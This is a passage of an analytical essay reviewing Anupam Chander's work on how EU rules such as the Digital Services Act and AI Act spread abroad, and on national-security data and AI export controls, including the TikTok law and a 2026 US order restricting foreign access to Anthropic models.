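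- Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to run different versions for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The last condition is the hardest to meet online. According to Rebecca Tushnet's notes on the *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium* (2023), the law professor Justin Hughes pointed out that about 20 companies dominate car manufacturing and still cater to the 35% of people who drive on the other side of the road. Companies can adapt a website to each country far more cheaply than they can adapt a car.

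Bradford stresses that market forces spread EU rules without the EU having to coerce anyone. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) treats conditions on market access as a form of coercion that spreads rules to people who had no say in them. Chander sits on ITIF's board, but his best-known objection concerns governments that willingly copy European rules.

### A Digital Services Act for Putin

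The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the EU's 2022 law on how online platforms handle content. Chander (2023), in *When the Digital Services Act Goes Global*, calls it a "meta law", meaning "public regulation of the private regulation" that platforms already carry out. Facebook and its rivals write rules about speech, decide which users have broken them and punish those users. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, they banned President Trump, and European leaders, including Angela Merkel, objected. The DSA requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content and to give users reasons for a removal and a way to appeal. The largest platforms must also assess the risks they create and reduce them. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

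Companies will probably apply some of these rules outside Europe, and people there may be glad of it. Keller (2022), in *The EU's new Digital Services Act and the Rest of the World*, expected platforms to offer clearer speech policies and better explanations of their algorithms globally. Chander concentrates on governments, which get no direct reward from the EU for copying the DSA but have their own reasons to do so. Disinformation and communal violence are serious problems in many poorer countries. Governments also resent platforms that label their statements false or take them down.

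At the Berkeley symposium in April 2023, Irene Roche Laguna, a European Commission official who helped design the DSA, asked, "What would Putin do with this instrument?" She said she wanted to think the DSA would pass that test. Chander turned her question into a thought experiment, asking whether it would raise human rights concerns if Russia copied the DSA into its own law.

The DSA doesn't define illegal speech and mostly leaves that to each country's law. A Russian copy would therefore help enforce Russian law, under which criticism of the invasion of Ukraine can be a crime.

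The DSA also creates a regulator in every member state, the Digital Services Coordinator. The title sounds clerical, but the holder can inspect a company's premises, impose the fines and ask a court to suspend a platform temporarily. Chander suggests that the Russian version might become a "Digital Czar". He goes through the law's main powers and imagines each in the wrong hands:

| Power | Purpose in Europe | Possible abuse |
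|---|---|---|
| Choosing "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first | Getting expert help to remove illegal content quickly | Appointing loyalists who report opposition speech |
| Approving researchers who may study platform data | Opening platforms to outside scrutiny | Admitting only researchers who favour the government |
| Certifying bodies that settle disputes over removals | Giving users a way to challenge platforms | Choosing referees who take the government's side |
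| Demanding information from platforms | Investigating breaches of the law | Finding out about the government's critics |
| Emergency measures and crisis protocols | Responding quickly to serious danger | Treating an opposition campaign as a disinformation crisis |
| Guidance on reducing risks | Helping platforms to improve | Pressing platforms to adopt the government's speech rules |
| Requiring a local legal representative | Giving regulators someone to hold responsible | Insisting on human staff and threatening to jail them |

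In Europe the Commission holds the emergency powers, but a single country that copied the law would have to give them to somebody in its own government.

Local staff have already faced threats in Russia, which passed a "Landing Law" in 2021 requiring large foreign internet companies to establish a presence there. That September, before parliamentary elections, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to arrest the companies' local employees. The DSA lets a company serve as the representative, so no individual has to risk arrest in that role, but a country copying the law could remove that protection by changing a few words.

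But Russia did all this without a DSA. It also blocked Facebook in 2022, complaining that the platform was restricting Russian state media. Chander shows that the DSA contains powers an autocrat would like, but not that copying it would make an autocrat more powerful. Copying it would make Putin's actions look slightly more respectable and perhaps give him a better excuse for them.

The argument is more convincing for the governments in between, which still care about looking lawful. India's information technology ministry ordered Twitter to take down posts promoting a BBC documentary about the prime minister. Nigeria banned Twitter in 2021 after the company deleted tweets by the president, and let it return about half a year later, reportedly on terms that included opening a local office. Chander's best evidence that lawmakers look to Europe for this kind of rule comes from Brazil, where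 a sponsor of a bill against "fake news" said that Germany's earlier law on illegal online content had inspired the drafters.

### What European courts can and cannot fix

Chander acknowledges many of the safeguards that surround the DSA. The coordinators are supposed to be independent, their powers are subject to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and judges can overrule them. He praises the law's transparency rules and says he aims to anticipate abuse, not to criticise the DSA.

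These limits do have some effect. After riots in France in July 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said the DSA would allow a ban on platforms that failed to immediately delete calls for revolt. The legal scholar Florence G'sell pointed out that the DSA allows only a temporary restriction, through a judicial authority, after a serious and persistent breach involving a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

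It is less clear whether the limits would hold against a hostile government inside the EU. A questioner at the Berkeley panel asked about Hungary, then under Viktor Orbán. According to Tushnet's notes, Chander urged caution, because the DSA repeatedly defers to national law on what is illegal and the system for settling Charter disputes had an enormous backlog. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, agreed that the risk was real, but said that a national government cannot rewrite an EU regulation and would have to use its powers within a European framework. Sawyer (2026), in *The Digital Services Act in the Context of Democratic Backsliding*, adds that decentralised enforcement prevents one government from censoring people in another member state, but would leave abuses at home to the courts. Critics inside the offending country would therefore have to wait for a ruling.

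Even if the reply is right, Chander's point holds for countries without independent courts. If judges make the DSA safe, a country that copies the statute without the judges has copied the dangerous part. As Chander puts it, "legal transplants do not necessarily carry the old soil". Joining a human rights treaty is not enough either. Russia was still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights when it passed the Landing Law and forced the Navalny app out of app stores. A West African regional court did rule Nigeria's Twitter ban unlawful, but about six months after the government had lifted it.

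One weakness of the Putin Test is that nearly every law fails it, since Putin could also abuse tax inspections and the police. Chander admits this, but answers that speech is special because politicians have the strongest motive to bend speech rules. But the test covers only the harm a government might do with a law, not the harm platforms might do without one. It is more useful for deciding which rules to copy than whether to copy any. A country with weak courts could adopt the duties to explain removals and publish reports, and leave out the trusted flaggers and emergency powers.

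### California's rival model

Lawmakers elsewhere do not always copy the EU. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2021) examines why American states suddenly took up privacy legislation after 2018. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and a month later California passed its Consumer Privacy Act, which journalists called "GDPR lite".

The authors accept that Europe led most of the world on privacy law. Some 142 countries had broad privacy laws by then, typically modelled on the GDPR. The EU also encouraged countries to follow it by letting data flow freely to those whose protections the Commission declares "adequate". The United States avoided that pressure by negotiating special arrangements for its companies, first in 2000 and again after the EU's highest court struck down the original deal in 2015. After nearly a quarter of a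 century of European privacy law, the United States still had no broad privacy law of its own.

California's law had a more local origin. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a ballot initiative that gathered about 629,000 signatures. Legislators feared the measure would be very hard to amend if it passed, so they rushed through their own bill to persuade him to withdraw his. Other states then borrowed from California. Connecticut's 2019 bill used the same definitions of personal information and covered businesses, and required the same "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link.

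Europe still helped indirectly. Large technology companies had already paid to comply with the GDPR, so a Californian law cost them less than it otherwise would have. Europe has also borrowed from California, which in 2003 began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Every other state eventually followed, and the GDPR later included a similar requirement.

This work carefully traces where the bills came from, but many of them never passed. Connecticut replaced its copy with a task force. Most of the states that have since enacted broad privacy laws, Connecticut included, used a model that Virginia adopted in 2021. That model borrows European law's distinction between "controllers" and "processors" of data and its duty to assess risky uses. California does seem to have started the American rush, as Chander and colleagues argue, but their expectation that its text would be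 the one to spread has not held up well. Bradford still disagrees about California itself, writing in an August 2025 opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune, *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, that the state used EU rules as a template.

### Who has copied the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, it requires risk management, data checks, record-keeping and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires disclosure, and it imposes few or no new duties on most other uses. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there.

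Experts disagreed early on about how far the EU AI Act's approach would spread. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels Effect were likely for parts of the Act. They thought other countries might trust the EU's drafting, the EU might promote its model through trade rules and international bodies, and companies already complying in Europe would find similar laws elsewhere less burdensome. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited effect, and Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, also saw good reasons to doubt that the Act would become a global standard.

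Bradford's fifth condition helps explain the doubts. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer has good reason to build one model that satisfies the strictest regulator, but a hiring or lending tool built on that model is much easier to adjust by country. If Chander is right that AI needs training for local circumstances, companies will make local versions anyway and will have less reason to apply European rules abroad.

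The record so far favours the sceptics. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators and named Canada and Brazil as the closest. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. Its drafters drew on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as well as EU rules, according to two Brazilian experts at a 2023 panel summarised in Georgetown Law's *AI Governance Series*. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists Chile as another country following the EU's approach.

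South Korea is the clearest case of a democracy that has followed the EU in passing an AI law, which Bradford calls a version of the AI Act. The law took effect in January 2026 and regulates "high-impact" AI, but it has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The AI Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A country can evidently adopt the Act's categories without its bans or heavy fines. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) describes an alternative to the Brussels Effect that fits this pattern better, in which the Act is one experiment among several and regulators learn from one another.

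Companies have gone further than legislatures in some respects. Bradford reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta accused the EU of overreach. But signing the code does not prove that a company behaves the same way outside the EU.

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. They would instead start by December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Any government that had copied the 2024 timetable would have imposed these duties earlier than the Commission itself wanted to.

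The United States moved further from the European approach under President Trump. In January 2025 he revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, and his AI Action Plan that July aimed to remove regulations that might slow development. Vice President Vance called the AI Act "excessive", and the administration also attacked the DSA as a tool of censorship. Sawyer describes how Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 over European rules for American technology companies, and the State Department later restricted visas for five people, including Breton. The Commission still fined X €120 million under the DSA that December.

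Some American states did not follow the White House. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law after securing changes that brought it closer to California's. Chander and colleagues had described much the same pattern for privacy.

Chander discussed the AI Act with Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators in the European Parliament, at a Georgetown event in July 2024. But his DSA article mentions the Act only in a footnote and does not apply the Putin Test to it, so applying the test here is an inference from his work. The Act seems less dangerous than the DSA in one respect, because it mostly regulates products rather than speech. But it exempts AI used solely for national security. It also lets police use live facial recognition in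 public to find certain suspects and missing people, normally with approval from a judge or an independent authority. In a country where judges obey the government, a copy of that clause would in effect permit surveillance. Regulators can also demand the training data of high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, the source code.

Some countries have already copied European AI rules. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law with risk categories in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one the following month. Neither country has the independent courts that the European law relies on.

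## National security and trade controls on data and AI

Some governments copy European rules, and many are also trying to keep their citizens' data away from foreign companies. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes how border controls on the internet, first aimed at what enters a country, came to cover what leaves it. China's "Great Firewall" began in the 1990s as a filter against unwelcome foreign ideas. A law adopted in 2016 also requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad.

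The United States has moved from protecting cross-border flows of information to restricting some of them. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block "informational materials" from crossing the border in either direction, and in 1994 it extended that protection to electronic transmissions. But a 2019 executive order let the Commerce Secretary ban technology services from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have also limited deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk.

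The EU restricts data exports to protect privacy rather than national security. In 2020 its highest court struck down the second transatlantic data deal because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

### Data localization squared

Data localization requires companies to keep data on servers inside the country. Chander's "data localization squared" also requires that local companies run those servers.

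Governments also look for providers that no foreign state can compel to hand over data, a condition Chander calls "immunity from foreign jurisdiction". An American company with a server in Paris still has to obey American law, because the order goes to the company wherever its servers are. If the US government orders it to hand over a French user's files and French law forbids that, the company must break one law or the other, and French officials fear it will break theirs. France's standard for secure cloud services limits each investor from outside the EU to 24% of a provider, and all such investors together to 39%.

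The idea has no obvious limit. A local company with a foreign branch or investor might also come under pressure. Chander asks whether the Chinese company Tencent's minority stake in Epic Games compromises the game *Fortnite*. A US law firm advised a Dutch ministry that it would be better not to employ Americans with access to the relevant data.

### The TikTok case

The best-known example is TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. When President Trump tried to ban it in 2020, government lawyers cited the Communist Party's supervision of private companies and a 2017 law that requires all organisations and citizens to assist Chinese intelligence. They also feared that Beijing would make the app spread propaganda. Chander calls these concerns serious. The 2017 law also tells intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, but he accepts that there is reason to doubt this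 safeguard works.

Federal courts blocked the 2020 ban. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the American app or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. Chander led two briefs by legal scholars supporting TikTok's claim that the law violated the First Amendment. In his article he quotes Justice William Brennan, who wrote in a 1965 case about communist mail from abroad that other countries' lack of free speech "can never justify emulating the practice of restrictive régimes".

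The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied a moderately strict test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The justices held that stopping China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users justified the law. They did not rely on the propaganda argument, the one to which Brennan's principle is a reply. They also rejected the complaint that other apps collect similar data, because Congress may address one part of a problem before the rest.

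The public cannot fully judge the threat because the alleged details that Congress discussed remain classified, as The Intercept (2025) pointed out. The Court based its ruling on the public record. Trump then delayed enforcement on his first day back in office, according to Reason's *Is Your Wi-Fi Router a National Security Threat?* (2026). In January 2026, a joint venture led by Oracle and other investors took over the American business. ByteDance kept just under 20%, the level at which the law counts an app as Chinese-controlled.

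### Hacking, spying and buying

Chander argues that ownership rules are easy to get around because foreign intelligence services can also get data by hacking, recruiting insiders or buying it. Hackers took records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and Russian agents reached several federal departments through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. Saudi Arabia recruited insiders at Twitter. Reporters used a free sample from a Florida data broker, containing 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany, to track people working at a US airbase.

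Officials can also respond to an attack by tightening the wrong control. After reportedly Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks in 2024, the government stepped up its programme to remove Chinese equipment, even though the hackers seem to have got in through equipment from the American companies Cisco and Fortinet.

These cases prove that a spy does not need to own a company to get its data, but not that ownership is unimportant. A company can discover a hack and fix the flaw, whereas an owner may have continuing access and can also change what users see. Buying data has become harder, because Congress passed the TikTok law in a package that also banned data brokers from selling sensitive data to adversary countries. Chander makes a better case for adding other defences than for abandoning limits on ownership.

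### What companies have tried

Companies try to convince foreign governments that they will not spy for their own. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the ideal a "Digital Switzerland", neutral between states. Chander finds a weakness in each approach:

| Response | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less data, or encrypt it | Apple began encrypting iPhones by default after Edward Snowden exposed US surveillance in 2013 | Many services need readable data to filter spam or target advertisements, and a government can compel any company that holds the key |
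| Store data locally | Microsoft offers to keep European customers' data in the EU | The host government may still fear orders to the foreign parent |
| Use a local trustee | A Deutsche Telekom unit controlled access to Microsoft's German cloud | High prices and technical problems ended the arrangement in 2018, and a trustee offers little protection if the parent can still reach the data |
| Move the company's legal home | The fashion retailer Shein moved from China to Singapore | Shein still depends on Chinese suppliers, and the move raised doubts in Beijing about its loyalty |
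| Fight the home government's demands | Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone | Companies still obey other orders, and courts may rule against them |
| Leave | Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010 | The company loses customers, data and economies of scale |

TikTok spent about $1.5 billion on Project Texas, a plan that combined several of these. Oracle would store American users' data and inspect the software, and a separate company with a government-approved board would manage the data and decide which posts to remove. US officials could demand changes to the source code and shut the app down if TikTok broke the agreement, but Congress still wanted the app sold.

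Chander points out that the plan would have given Washington many of the powers it objected to China having. ByteDance tried to stop US officials from changing the recommendation algorithm just because they disliked what it recommended. This is his best evidence that security controls can threaten free speech at home, but it also weakens his 2023 call for an AI "kill switch".

### What the controls cost

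Chander uses drones to illustrate how restrictions reduce competition. Congress's auditors found that after the Interior Department restricted Chinese models, two of its agencies no longer had enough drones for fighting wildfires. The agencies turned to alternatives such as helicopters, which can cost more and put crews at greater risk. China has faced similar problems with "Delete America", a 2022 order requiring state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. One commentator compared a Chinese substitute for Windows to the 2009 version of Windows.

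Chander's main example of lost trade is a January 2025 rule that effectively bars Chinese cars from the United States because their software could track drivers or let someone crash the car remotely. Mexico objected that its own car industry uses Chinese parts. Critics also said the rule would keep cheap electric cars from Americans and so slow the response to climate change. As for retaliation, China created a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign entities in September 2020, weeks after Trump's orders against TikTok and the messaging app WeChat.

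Most of this evidence consists of individual cases, and some comes from carmakers and governments with money at stake. The auditors' report is the strongest evidence because it measured a loss to the government that imposed the restriction. Chander's examples establish that the controls are expensive, but he does not estimate their total cost or compare it with the cost of a successful attack, so the examples do not establish that the expense is unjustified.

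### Licences for AI

Chander's last case study is AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies had almost unrestricted access to advanced American chips and models, 23 countries under US arms embargoes had almost none, and all other countries faced limits and licence requirements. For the first time the controls covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers set during training that are needed to run a model. Companies could send these weights only to facilities whose ultimate parent company was based in an acceptable country.

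In May 2025, Chander reports, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026 and states that the government had never enforced it. The statement in Chander's abstract that AI systems "now need licenses for export" was therefore out of date for models when the article appeared, though advanced chips still needed licences.

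On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government let some vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

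The episode fits Chander's account closely. The advice to the Dutch ministry about American staff had seemed extreme, and here a government applied the same reasoning to a whole company. Officials also had wide discretion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that they did not publish the order, and Rasser (2026) complained in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard process for evaluating such risks. CEPA judged that an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt the people defending against them and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground. But Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, and an 18-day shutdown is too short to show lasting damage to trade.

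The current rules focus on chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, an intrusive inquiry of the kind Chander predicted. The rule also supports his claim that such controls can be circumvented, since it aims to stop companies from renting chips they cannot import. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

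Chinese retaliation has led the United States to suspend at least one control. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths the next month, and both countries then suspended their measures. The American suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

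China also restricts exports of AI technology. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Many observers saw this as a way to give Beijing a say over any sale. The listing fits Chander's account of barriers on both sides, but it restricted only the export of the technology itself, whereas the American order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from even using the models.

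### Limits on spying

If governments distrust foreign companies because other states can order those companies to spy, Chander would have those states restrict such orders. Stronger privacy laws would also leave less data for anyone to steal or buy.

Chander's model for limiting surveillance is a 2022 order by President Biden that helped secure the current transatlantic data deal. The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate to a recognised intelligence priority, and it lets foreigners complain to a special tribunal. Chander wanted Congress to write these limits into Section 702, the law that allows US agencies to target foreigners abroad, before it expired in April 2026. Ultimately, he wants a treaty against mass spying.

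He admits that many people will find the treaty fanciful and that states might cheat. One of his precedents is a 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi, after which Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply. It is a limited precedent because it targeted the theft of commercial secrets, not the surveillance of ordinary people. Japan is a better example because it gave the EU new assurances about surveillance in return for easier data flows. That suggests the approach can work between allies, who have less reason to suspect each other of lying.

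The remedy also does little to address US concerns about AI exports. The US government restricts chip exports because it fears what China could build with the chips, and a promise not to read Americans' messages would not reduce that fear.

### When privacy law restricts trade

Privacy rules can keep foreign companies out even when nobody cites security. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered the European Commission to stop sending personal data through Microsoft 365 to countries without approved protections. If an engineer in India, Nigeria or the Philippines opened a file on a European server, that could count as a transfer. Chander sees this as harmful to development, because online work lets people in poorer countries earn money from richer ones. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025 after changes to the contract and the data flows, so a company with Microsoft's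 resources could meet the requirements.

In *Privacy and/or Trade* (2023), Chander and the Berkeley law professor Paul Schwartz count more than 60 countries outside the EU that judge whether other countries protect privacy well enough to receive personal data. They apply the test in different ways, which favours big companies, because smaller ones may not be able to afford the lawyers. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect privacy, but a country may have to show that its restrictions are necessary and do not discriminate arbitrarily. Chander and Schwartz propose a global privacy agreement, with standards written by privacy experts and enforced through the trade system. The EU would be hard to persuade, because it regards data protection as a fundamental right and refuses to bargain over it in trade talks.

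Trade agreements can also make it harder to check algorithms for discrimination. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally forbids governments from demanding a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting a company sell the program. This protects trade secrets from governments that might pass them to local rivals. Regulators and courts can still demand the code for a specific investigation, but a routine audit before anyone has complained might not qualify.

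Chander's 2017 remedy avoids much of this difficulty because it relies on a program's data and results rather than its code. Those may not always be enough. With the patient-care program that predicted spending instead of illness, investigators also had to know what its designers had set it to predict. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source-code clauses in WTO talks, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.
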